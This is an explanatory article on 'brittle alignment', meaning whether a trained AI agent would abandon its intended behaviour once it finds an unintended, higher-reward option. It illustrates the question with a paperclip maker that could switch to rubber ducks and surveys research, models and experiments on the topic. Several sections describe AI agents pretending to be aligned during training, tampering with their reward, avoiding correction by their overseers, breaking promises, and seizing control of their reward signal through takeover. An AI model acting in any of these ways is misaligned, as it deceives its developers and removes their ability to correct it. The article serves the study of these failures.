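# Whether trained alignment can be brittle, shifting once an agent finds alternative reward sources

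## An honest agent that later finds a better reward

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. An agent's alignment is brittle if the agent behaves well and hides nothing, but would stop behaving well if it found an alternative reward source. Such a source is an action or signal that the developers did not intend and that yields at least as much reward as the intended behaviour. Much of the writing on how alignment could fail instead concerns systems that misbehave from the start, or that behave well only while someone is watching. Reward is the number that a training process assigns to an agent's behaviour and uses to adjust the agent. The grader is whatever produces that number, such as a set of tests, a human rater or a second model that imitates human ratings.

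The term "brittle alignment" comes from *Is “brittle alignment” good enough?*, a question that a user called the8thbit posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 May 2023. The8thbit imagined an AI that makes as many paperclips as it can until it discovers that making rubber ducks brings more reward for the same effort. It then switches to ducks and stops being aligned. Nobody had trained it to deceive, and the ducks are not a means of making more paperclips. The agent might discover the better reward by itself or learn of it from an adversary, though the8thbit also considered that a contented agent might prefer not to look. This case is difficult for safety work because an inspection the day before the switch would find no plan to make ducks, and even a perfect deception detector would find no deception.

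the8thbit compared reward to hashing to explain how such an option could exist. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share an output. A good hash function can only make these collisions rare and hard to find. A neural network that reduces a whole situation to one score might likewise score some action unrelated to paperclips as high as paperclips. Having more inputs than outputs does make shared scores likely, but an equal score gives the agent no reason to switch, and we can't infer from the counts how often an unrelated action scores higher. Hash functions are also designed to scatter similar inputs, whereas trained networks tend to give similar inputs similar scores, so their mistakes need not be arbitrary.

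One reply on the forum instead compared the problem to what biologists call a superstimulus, an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the one for which the response evolved. The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that birds would sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs in preference to their own. The reply gave modern synthetic foods and pornography as human cases. Unlike the collision comparison, this one captures the fact that the alternative beats the original. A plaster egg draws a stronger response because it has more of what the bird already responds to, such as size and colour, so the paperclip maker's superstimulus would probably be a sort of exaggerated paperclip and not a duck. Developers could therefore look for superstimuli by exaggerating the features they know the agent uses, but they would have no such guide to an arbitrary collision.

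Both comparisons assume that the agent has an internal scorer and uses it to choose its actions, but training does not guarantee this.

### What reward does in training, and what is left of it afterwards

Reinforcement learning is the standard way of turning reward into a policy, the agent's learned rule for choosing actions in each situation. The developers let the model act through many episodes, each a self-contained attempt at a task. The grader scores the attempts. An algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions which preceded high scores become more likely and actions which preceded low scores become less likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, gives the rule for the basic version of the method: the push on an action at time t is proportional to its return,

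Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of the episode, in which case every action in the episode gets the same credit.

This procedure doesn't give the reward to the model. Ringer's essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* compares reinforcement learning to selective breeding, instead of the usual example of a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. Reward likewise selects among possible settings of the weights, and the model need never observe it. During ordinary training, the model therefore "discovers" that ducks earn more reward through a mechanical process. It happens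 to make a duck, the grader scores the duck above a paperclip, and the update makes ducks more likely next time. If the model never tries a duck, the high score that a duck would have earned has no effect.

Most deployed models run with fixed weights and without a grader, so after release there is usually no reward for ducks to increase. "Finding a better reward" may mean that the developers are still training the model on its work in deployment, with a grader that scores the ducks. It may also mean that the agent acquired an internal goal that correlated with reward during training, and that ducks serve this goal better.

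The agent may instead be acting on its beliefs about graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition includes graders outside training, such as a monitor that watches a deployed model. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a pure reward-seeker would do when it sees no prospect of reward, but thinks it plausible that the agent would keep acting as though it were still in training, in case it is.

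The interpretation that the agent has an internal goal predates the rubber duck example. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a cleaning robot whose learned goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, vacuuming the floor is the easiest way to get dust, so the robot cleans well and scores well. Then it comes across a potted plant, finds that soil fills the bag faster, and stops cleaning. The paper also considers an agent that at first knows only a simple strategy, which suits its developers, but after running for long enough thinks of a complicated one that does not.

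Neither agent deceives anyone, but neither changes its goal. The robot wanted dust both before and after it found the plant, and only the best way to get dust changed. If the paperclip maker works like this, it never valued paperclips for their own sake, and "aligned" described its behavior rather than its goal.

### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralization, goal drift and deceptive alignment

Reward hacking means getting high reward by a route the designers did not intend, as when a paperclip maker runs one clip past the factory's counter a thousand times. The8thbit thought the duck case was different, because people usually apply the term where the designers specified the goal badly, as with a racing-game program that circles to collect the same points instead of finishing the race. The paperclip maker in the duck case had a well-defined goal and pursued it until it discovered the reward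 for ducks. This distinction is shaky, because if an actual grader gives more reward for ducks than for paperclips, the grader contains an error, and an agent that exploits it is reward hacking, only later. If the developers' specification is correct, the error must be in what the agent learned from it.

Goal misgeneralization is a fault of that kind, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but differ on new data, and training may produce either. The paper uses the term for cases where the system can still do the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour fits another goal. The definition does not require an inner representation of the goal or a "desire"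 to pursue it. In a stock example, repeated in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level. Similarly, a paperclip maker would misgeneralize if all the wire in its training factory came in red bins, and it went on emptying red bins in a plant where they hold rubber.

In such cases a new setting exposes a wrong goal, even if no richer reward draws the agent away. One of Shah and colleagues' examples is nearly the reverse of the duck case. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then substituted a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe its reward and could have explored to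 find the right order. This is a single agent in a simulated world, but it is enough to refute the idea that an agent shaped by reward will always go where it sees that the reward is higher.

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal over a long task or interaction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied it in models with fixed weights as messages accumulated in the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). They distinguished this unintentional drift from deliberate deception. For example, an agent assigned to make paperclips might read weeks of emails from colleagues who admire rubber ducks, make a few ducks to oblige them, and end up making little else. This kind of drift doesn't require the agent to discover anything about reward, whereas The8thbit's agent changes at a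 definite moment because it finds a better reward.

Deceptive alignment is behaving well during training in order to protect or later pursue a different, concealed goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a small grid that wants to reach corner B while its trainers want it to reach corner A. There are two training episodes and then three in deployment, and the trainers will rewrite the robot's goal if it goes to B in training. A robot that heads straight for B gets there once. One that goes to A twice and then does as it likes gets there three times, so pretending pays. For this to work the agent must

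- have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights;
- understand that training is selecting it for some particular objective, and have an idea what that objective is;
- expect the threat of modification to go away eventually.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "schemers" only for agents that seek reward in training as a way of gaining power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A scheming paperclip maker would have wanted ducks all along and made paperclips to keep its trainers from interfering. The honest one is hiding nothing about ducks that an overseer could catch, but the two could have identical training records. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about a deceptive system and one that does what its designers intend. It also applies to an honest system that would switch to ducks if it learned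 about them.

### Three routes to a shift

An agent can arrive at the ducks in several ways, and they leave different evidence behind.

A shift by retraining is a change of goal caused by further updates to the weights. For example, *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* describes how a language model trained for long enough against a fixed reward model eventually learns to exploit its flaws. The superstimulus reply's author also had this route in mind, and argued in an earlier post, *The alignment stability problem*, that an agent which keeps learning after deployment will effectively shift its alignment, even if it never tries to change its preferences. The same post noted that the deep networks of the time did not learn after deployment, so the argument applies to systems that developers retrain or that learn as they work.

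A shift by context is a change in behaviour caused by what the model has read or experienced, while its weights stay fixed. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that two models kept to their assigned goal through 30 steps of simulated stock trading, despite pressure to abandon it. When the same models took over from a weaker model that had already strayed from the goal, they mostly drifted further.

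When an agent behaves worse because its beliefs have changed, the shift shows that its earlier good conduct depended on a belief about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues took a late training snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training and trained it on invented documents about what the grader prefers. The model broke an explicit promise in 87% of runs after training on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, against 9% after training on documents describing one that rewards honesty. This training altered the model's weights, but the documents only described the grader's preferences, and nobody rewarded the model for breaking promises.

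### A changed goal or a condition that was always there

Suppose the paperclip maker starts making ducks. Its goal may have changed, or its policy may always have been to make whatever earns the most reward, which used to be paperclips. Its training record can't show which explanation is right. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a button that always lights a lamp ten seconds after it is pressed, in a setting where nothing else lights the lamp. An agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light will both press the button as often as they can. The only way to tell them apart is to add another way of lighting the lamp.

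The equivalent test for the paperclip maker is to repeat the discovery on a copy saved beforehand. If the copy switches to ducks as soon as it learns how much reward they earn, with no change to its weights, then it was already disposed to switch and the discovery only triggered that disposition. If it learns the same facts but keeps making paperclips until further training has reinforced duck-making, then the training changed the policy. Another test is to remove the ducks' advantage. An agent with a conditional policy should return to paperclips once it learns that ducks no longer earn more reward, while an agent that has come to value ducks will keep making them even when that earns it less.

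A model with fixed weights computes the same function before and after it discovers a better reward, so any shift in its behavior between contexts reflects a conditional policy, and the question is what the condition is. It could be a belief that another course of action brings more reward, as the rubber-duck story requires. It could also be something much less like a motive. Several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested, though not OpenAI's GPT-5.1, went astray after a predecessor's bad record was added to their context, and a tendency to continue patterns in the context would produce that without any belief about reward.

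Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of a model's beliefs about reward. They gave a model opposite beliefs about what the grader wants and what its users or developers want, then swapped the two. A reward-seeker should change its behavior to match what it believes the grader wants, while a model that follows its developers' intent should do what it believes they want. These two kinds of model are usually indistinguishable when the grader and developers agree. A test like this can expose a conditional policy before it causes harm, but only under conditions that someone thinks to try, which for the paperclip maker would have to include ducks.

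## Theoretical arguments on whether a trained agent would switch goals

Suppose a grader gives the paperclip maker 1.0 reward for each hour it spends making paperclips and, through an oversight, would give it 1.3 for each hour spent making rubber ducks. So far the agent has made only paperclips. Whether it switches when it learns that ducks earn more reward depends on how it chooses its actions, and three simple designs behave differently.

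A reward planner predicts how much reward each plan would earn and carries out the plan with the highest total. It switches from paperclips to ducks once it is confident that ducks earn 1.3 an hour, as long as it has time to make up the reward lost in switching. If refitting the factory takes ten hours without reward, ducks earn 1.3 × (H − 10) over the next H hours and paperclips earn H, so switching earns more when H is more than about 43. A reward planner may also test whether ducks earn more. Suppose that it needs no refit, sees a 1% chance that ducks earn 1.3 an hour, and otherwise expects them to earn nothing. An hour's test loses 1.0 if ducks earn nothing and gains 0.3 for every hour left if they earn 1.3. The test is worthwhile if the agent has more than 330 hours left.

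A paperclip planner also predicts the consequences of its plans, but scores them by the number of paperclips they would produce. It can predict exactly how much reward it would get for making ducks and still not make them, because an hour spent making ducks produces no paperclips. It would make ducks only as a means to more paperclips, for instance if it expected the developers to replace an agent that got little reward.

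An agent that acts from habit makes no predictions. Training has made it likely to take certain actions in certain situations, so news that making ducks earns reward won't change its behavior unless it has learned to respond to that kind of news. Otherwise, it will switch to making ducks only if it happens to make some and training reinforces this.

Developers choose the reward and the learning algorithm, but they don't directly choose which of these designs training produces. Much of the theoretical dispute is about which one to expect.

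### Whether training produces agents that pursue reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued against the assumption that reinforcement learning by definition produces a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Turner, an AI safety researcher, expected trained agents to value reward only secondarily, because each update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, those computations are probably about trash, cans and arm movements. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but it has no history of acting for the sake of updates, so this knowledge alone gives it no reason to seize the button.

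This argument depends on what the agent learns first. It works for a robot that learns to clean before it knows reward exists. But by the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. It may think about its grader from the first episodes, and the updates can strengthen those thoughts whenever they lead to a high score. Turner accepted this in 2025 and now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

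Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner pointed out that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would eventually cross the world to take it. Turner's objection defeats the guarantee, but the paperclip maker only has to try ducks, not every action, and if a company runs thousands of copies of the agent, one of them may well do so.

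Another argument for reward planners is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making this their main aim. In the factory, a paperclip planner and a reward planner both earn 1.0 an hour while they know only about paperclips, so selection doesn't favour either. Once ducks turn up during training, the reward planner earns 0.3 an hour more, and selection favours it.

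A learning algorithm that only reinforces actions can also produce something like a planner, a policy that follows the reward when it moves. In the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer gwern gave the example of a network that repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the developers stop training and move the reward to the right-hand lever. The developers could instead train a recurrent network, which has a running memory, and feed it the history of its rewards. With its weights frozen, this network might pull the wrong lever five times, get nothing, and abruptly switch to the other.

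Gwern's example is a good reply to Turner because it shows how an agent could change its behavior after release with no further training. However, the network must receive its rewards as input, and most deployed language models do not. The network in the example also switches levers because its old one has stopped giving reward, whereas paperclips still earn 1.0 after the agent gets information about ducks. A network would leave a lever that still gave reward only if it had learned in training that other levers sometimes give more.

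Herd, who wrote the superstimulus reply described earlier, argued in the same discussion that smarter planners will pursue reward more closely. Herd thinks humans already optimize for reward, but badly. Most people say they would refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that simulates a life of maximally rewarding experiences. Herd suggested that they refuse because they vividly imagine the suffering of the family they would leave behind, which outweighs all the pleasures they picture less clearly. A better planner would add up the predicted rewards more accurately. Another participant objected that some very rational people choose against reward when it conflicts with things they value. The human case can't settle this, because a person who refuses the machine may be miscounting rewards or may care about their family.

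Even if Turner is right, the paperclip maker could still switch to ducks. His claim is about agents that want the reward signal itself and would, for example, overwrite the stored number. In 2025 he distinguished this from specification gaming, the more familiar kind of reward hacking, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. He agreed that leading models often game specifications. An agent that tries to do whatever the grader counts as success can start making ducks without being interested in the stored number. Redwood Research describes several agents similar to the reward planner, including one that wants developers to select it for deployment even if it has to give up reward. Such an agent would make ducks only if it expected that to get it deployed.

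### Refusing a reward that would change the agent

Turner argued that a capable agent could foresee that a large reward might change its goals, just as a person can know that heroin might change what they want without trying it. Later in 2022 he defined value drift as a substantial change, caused by reinforcement, in the balance among the learned influences on an agent's everyday decisions. In the paperclip maker, one such influence might steer towards making paperclips and another towards saving wire. If making a single duck earned 1,000 reward, the update could make the agent much more likely to make ducks in many situations. A paperclip planner that understood this would avoid making ducks because it would foresee ending up with few paperclips.

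For this to work, the agent must control what it explores and predict, before trying the ducks, how an update would change it. To prevent an early accident, Turner proposed keeping the reward button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. This precaution requires developers to know about the reward source, so they couldn't apply it to ducks they had overlooked.

An agent might also resist without such foresight. *peligrietzer's shortform* gives the example of taking ketamine before studying mathematics. The experience reinforces the decision to take the drug, but the person also learns that it has consequences that conflict with a value they already hold. Because reinforcement is gradual, the person can end up more opposed to ketamine than before. This argument works best for a learner that remembers what happened last time. A language model in training usually starts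 each episode with no memory of the previous ones, so it could make ducks in thousands of episodes without being able to notice the pattern.

Foresight could even lead a paperclip planner to make ducks. If the developers are still training it, it may expect updates to weaken its paperclip goal whenever it scores badly. It could then make ducks to protect that goal, hoping that the updates will strengthen this reasoning too. Hubinger and colleagues' robot went to corner A for a similar reason. Whether a foresighted planner makes ducks therefore depends on whether it expects the update to reinforce a liking for ducks or a habit of making ducks for the sake of paperclips.

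Turner also suggested that an agent that can't avoid a reward could influence what the reward reinforces by controlling its thoughts. For example, if a kidnapper stimulated a victim's reward circuitry to cause addiction, the victim could imagine saving a puppy during the stimulation, so that the brain reinforced kindness instead. Turner conceded that real people can't do this. One commenter added that the agent would have to separate its thinking from reality while the reward arrives, so the defence can only help against rare and predictable events, not against slow drift through everyday work.

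### Learning where the reward comes from

The term wireheading refers to experiments of the 1950s in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an idealized agent with a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own inputs as it likes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls the box a precise analogy to the rat's bar for agents that learn from reward, and notes that such agents choose to use it. An agent that plans for reward and has the box available would be expected to use it, but this doesn't explain how an agent that had been doing its job would come to prefer the box.

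Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from reward can never fully separate the message from what the message is about. Cohen explained the argument with an example on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees, and both explanations fit all the data. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent concludes that reward depends on what the camera sees. Its best plan is then to control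 what the camera sees and make sure that nobody ever interferes.

The paperclip maker could do the same with the counter at the end of its production line. Before the test it might make paperclips diligently and have no plan to do anything else, so this argument comes close to the8thbit's story of an honest agent that makes a discovery. Cohen's version depends on five assumptions:

- the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would;
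- it plans rationally under uncertainty, and runs a test when the information is worth the cost;
- it doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the intended explanation;
- tests are cheap;
- some course of action would give it lasting control over the signal, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world.

All this applies to an agent that chooses its actions to maximize reward, and Turner doubts that training produces such agents. An agent that plans to make paperclips could run the same test on its counter, learn how reward works, and go back to making paperclips. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe what an agent that plans for reward would do, but their argument can't show that a given trained model is such an agent.

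Cohen gives a chess program as an example of an agent to which the argument does not apply. The program could attribute its rewards to winning, or to a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game. The second explanation is so much more complicated that a rational agent would never test it. But an agent that regularly works with cameras and computers already needs those concepts, so the unintended explanation adds little complexity.

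Developers might try to rule out the camera explanation by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to cancel the rewards that result. Cohen replied that the agent could adjust its explanation to "the number that the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button". Enough such exceptions might make the explanation too complicated for the agent to consider. He would like researchers to find out whether this works.

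He also proposed designs that break one of the assumptions. A short-sighted agent that cares only about the next hour's reward probably can't take over the world in an hour, but if it could break the clock in an hour and a half, it might extend its own deadline. A pessimistic agent judges every plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible, and asks a human mentor to act when all its options look bad. A pessimistic paperclip maker would skip the one-hour duck test in the opening example because it would assume ducks earn nothing. But if it saw good evidence that ducks earn at least 1.3, its pessimism would no longer stop it from switching to ducks.

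### Judging plans by the current reward function

Cohen's agent interferes with the information that reaches its grader. An agent could also rewrite the grader. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat both as reward tampering, meaning inappropriate influence on the process that produces reward. In their model, a standard agent planning at time k tries to maximize

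Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over future times t, where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the setting of the reward function at that time. The agent's actions can affect Θₜ, so it can raise the total by changing the function. The remedy, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007, is to have the agent maximize

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

instead, which scores every future state with the reward function in force when the agent makes its plan.

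Suppose the paperclip maker's reward program gives 1.0 an hour for paperclips and nothing for ducks, but the agent can edit the program so that ducks earn 1.3. A standard agent makes the edit because 1.3 is more than 1.0. An agent that evaluates futures with its current reward program scores the duck-filled future at 0, so it has no incentive to tamper with the program, however capable it becomes.

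This remedy doesn't help in the opening example, where the current program already gives 1.3 for ducks by mistake, so the agent can make ducks without tampering with anything. Everitt and colleagues say that their definition of tampering excludes this kind of gaming of a reward function. Their result protects against alternative reward sources that the agent would have to create, but not against those that the developers created by accident.

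Whether an agent tampers with its reward function or avoids correction depends heavily on how it plans for changes to that function. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges outcomes by its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that judges outcomes by its current function but plans as if no correction could affect its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it accepts the correction and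 collects diamonds.

An agent that actively protects its goal from accidental changes will also keep its developers from correcting a faulty goal. Everitt and colleagues say that the decision to build such an agent depends on whether it matters more to guard the reward function against accidents or to let the user change it.

Their proof that the diamond collector has no incentive to tamper assumes that the reward function does not affect the world directly, and that the reward depends only on the state of the world, regardless of which function is in force. The first assumption could fail if other agents can inspect the function, since the diamond collector might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A larger limitation is that the proof applies only to an agent that actually maximizes the second sum. Developers who train a neural network on that objective may still get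 a habit agent or a planner with some other goal, a problem that Everitt and colleagues leave aside.

They also analyse an agent that tries to satisfy the user's intended reward function and treats what the user provides only as evidence about it. Such a paperclip maker could suspect that the 1.3 for ducks was a mistake and would have reason to ask. This is the only design they have analysed so far that could handle the opening example, but the designers must specify in advance how the evidence relates to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

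### Changes of goal with no better reward on offer

The agent that avoids its user shows why a planner with one clear goal might keep that goal. In *The alignment stability problem*, Herd doubted that this would protect a neural network that has several goals and keeps learning. As the network learns, its concepts change, and its goals may come to refer to different things. A paperclip-making AI that reads about stationery might start to count plastic clips as paperclips, then binder clips, and eventually staples, though it would still describe its goal in the same words. If it also cared about low costs and safe working conditions, it might resolve the conflicts among its goals by keeping only one of them.

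According to *Two notions of a goal* (2025), feedback keeps shaping a continual learner's goals while the agent acts on them. A model with fixed weights can reinterpret "paperclip" within one long conversation, but the next conversation starts from the old concept unless something carries the new one over.

Humans keep learning and have many goals, yet their main values often last. Herd observed that people who lose their religion mostly still want to help others and only change their minds about how. But human lives are short, and people keep receiving rewards, such as pleasure at making someone happy, that may keep their values stable. Herd also mentioned a friend who was sad and angry when they got married, stopped being so after treatment for sleep apnea, and got divorced.

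Turner's account of value drift suggests that an agent would protect its dominant values. Herd granted that this might prevent a sudden change, but thought that the agent could miss a slow one over years and might not keep several goals in balance. Developers could also watch for changes and correct them, as long as the agent keeps accepting correction. By 2024 Herd had come to expect developers to build AI that follows instructions, partly because people could then notice and correct such shifts.

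Philosophical arguments could also change an agent's goals. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that our values are unreliable because evolution produced them for reasons unrelated to their truth. If such an argument is right, human values need drastic revision, so an AI that accepted it might abandon the values its developers gave it. Dale and Saad think a system that becomes unaligned this way is probably susceptible to other failures. The cases they describe require an agent that acts on its philosophical conclusions, which people often don't do.

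Alignment is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it when given the chance to examine and change it. Lucassen and colleagues (2024) proposed that the ability to do long tasks could threaten this stability. Long tasks require what they call stepping back, which means dropping an approach that isn't working and returning to the larger aim. For example, someone who can't prove one lemma tries another, and someone who can't find a light switch in the dark fetches a phone for light. An agent gets stuck if it never steps back, but gets nothing done if it does so constantly. It is efficient to step back exactly when a fresh look would change the agent's priorities, a condition they call counterfactual priority change.

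If an agent learns this rule in a general form, it may apply it to its highest instructions as well as to lemmas. The paperclip maker might reconsider a bad wire supplier, then a slow machine, and then "make paperclips because the developers said so". Suppose its good behaviour rests on conflicting preferences that it would revise if it thought about them. Reconsidering them would then change its priorities, so under the rule it should reconsider them.

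Lucassen and colleagues ran preliminary tests on leading language models for two risk factors: unstable preferences and stepping back according to this rule. Both increased with the models' scale and capability. This fits the hypothesis, but the tests measured the two factors separately and did not show a model abandoning its goal because it had stepped back.

The hypothesis also requires that long tasks demand stepping back, that this skill generalizes widely, that it extends to the agent's own values, and that reflecting on those values changes them for the worse. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would have a 41% chance of holding. Humans are a partial counterexample, since they readily change tactics on small problems but can go for years without re-examining their priorities. An agent also can't follow the rule exactly, because it would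 have to know what a fresh look would conclude before taking one. It has to rely on signs such as a lack of progress, and it would see few of those if its paperclip factory were running smoothly.

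## Mathematical models of how training favours reward-seeking

Suppose the developers are still training the paperclip maker, and it still earns 1.3 units of reward an hour for making ducks and 1.0 for making paperclips. How soon it switches to making mostly ducks depends partly on how much more reward they bring, but mostly on how often it makes them to begin with.

### How long a rare action takes to spread

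In the simplest case, the agent makes ducks in any given hour with probability p and paperclips with probability 1 − p. One adjustable number u, the logit, sets this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

At u = 0 the agent makes ducks half the time, and at u = −13.8 it makes them about one hour in a million. Let D be the reward advantage of ducks, here 0.3, so that the average reward is 1.0 + pD. A small increase in u raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, and so raises the average reward by p(1 − p)D times it. If the algorithm moves u towards higher average reward at a speed k that the developers choose, then

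du/dt = k p(1 − p) D

This is the expected policy gradient for two actions. The factor p appears because the grader can only score the ducks that the agent actually makes. Solving the equation for the time until p reaches 1/2 gives

t = (w − 1/w + 2 ln w) / (kD)

where w = (1 − p)/p is the odds against ducks at the start. When p is small, t is about 1/(pkD).

With k set to 1, an agent that starts at one duck-making hour in a million needs about 3.3 million updates before it makes ducks half the time. If someone first demonstrates duck-making and this raises p to one in a hundred, the agent needs about 360 updates. The demonstration cuts the number of updates roughly 9,000-fold without changing the reward, whereas doubling the reward advantage only halves it.

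An agent can therefore train for a long time with a better reward available and remain unchanged because it never tried the alternative. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that exploration likewise determines which motives the reward function evaluates.

The formula also suggests that developers would get little warning. In the example, 99% of the waiting time passes before ducks reach one hour in 10,000. Developers who inspect 10,000 hours of work at the start have about a 1% chance of seeing a duck.

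The 9,000-fold figure depends on the update rule. Another rule, the natural policy gradient, cancels the factor p(1 − p), leaving du/dt = kD, and the same demonstration then cuts the time only threefold. But both equations average over infinitely many attempts, and real training uses a limited number. If each update draws on 1,000 attempts, an agent that makes ducks one time in a million will need about 1,000 updates to make its first duck under either rule. After the demonstration, it would make about ten ducks in the first 1,000 attempts.

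The research group Geodesic simulated a similar choice with a third option, failure. Honest attempts at a set of tasks succeed 80% of the time, while a hack always gets the reward. When the hack starts out unlikely, the simulated agent first learns to do the tasks honestly, then turns sharply towards the hack if training goes on long enough. The agent has no hidden motive, and the shift comes from further training. When the simulation uses exact average updates, the agent always reaches the highest reward eventually, so a good starting point can only delay the hack, though the delay may outlast the training.

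When the simulation uses small samples, runs from the same starting point end in different places by chance. Some starting points that looked safe under exact updates then lead to hacking because the agent happened to try the hack early. Geodesic presents these simulations as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way. The simulated agent has a separate logit for each option, whereas in a neural network an update that strengthens one behaviour can change many others.

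### Motives that earn the same reward

If two options earn the same reward, training increases the lead of the one that starts out more likely. Geodesic applied this to motives by giving an agent an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that did equally well on the training tasks. The starting mixture of the two did not affect the agent's performance during training, but outside training the agent behaved well only if the aligned way of thinking had started out more common.

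*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the AI does. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the AI believes will lead to a particular result. To predict whether a pattern will survive, one works out what it would make the AI do, then traces on a causal diagram whether those actions would give the pattern more influence over the AI's later behaviour. A pattern is "fit" to the extent that the actions it causes would increase its influence.

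The fitness of a motivation can depend on the agent's options. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent that wants a high reward number in its log files. As long as passing the tests is the best way to get one, training strengthens this motivation. If the agent can edit the log without affecting the reward that training uses, the edit doesn't increase the motivation's fitness. Developers who had only seen the agent pass tests could easily mistake it for one that cared about tests, until it got access to the log.

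They describe three families of motivation that would all have the greatest possible fitness in a simple training process:

- Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something else close to the cause of their own selection. A fitness-seeking paperclip maker would switch to ducks once it believed that ducks score better.
- Schemers pursue something that their selection makes possible later, such as long-term power. A scheming paperclip maker would make whatever helped it to keep its influence.
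- Optimal kludges are bundles of narrower drives that together earn full reward, such as "keep the wire feed full" and "clear the counter when it jams". News about ducks would mean nothing to most of these drives, so this paperclip maker would probably carry on as before.

All three agents could have the same training record. Mallen and Shlegeris use what they call implicit priors to choose between the families. These priors cover everything apart from selection that makes a motivation more or less likely. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow drives. Schemers could have any of a vast number of long-term goals, so there are more ways to be a schemer than a fitness-seeker. But a schemer must also work out why reward serves its goal, and training may favour agents that skip this step.

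These considerations conflict, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves. One commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Another argued that a preference for speed is not a prior if slow reasoning lowers the reward, because ordinary selection for reward already accounts for it. Mallen agreed for some cases, such as an explicit penalty on length, but noted that a network's limited depth restricts how many steps of reasoning it can do in a single forward pass, whatever the reward.

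A bundle of narrow drives also does worse on new tasks that the drives don't cover. If the agent knows what would score well on such a task, training strengthens the more general motivation that uses this knowledge. The bundle might still survive if developers use only a few kinds of grader, because one drive for each kind could then earn full reward.

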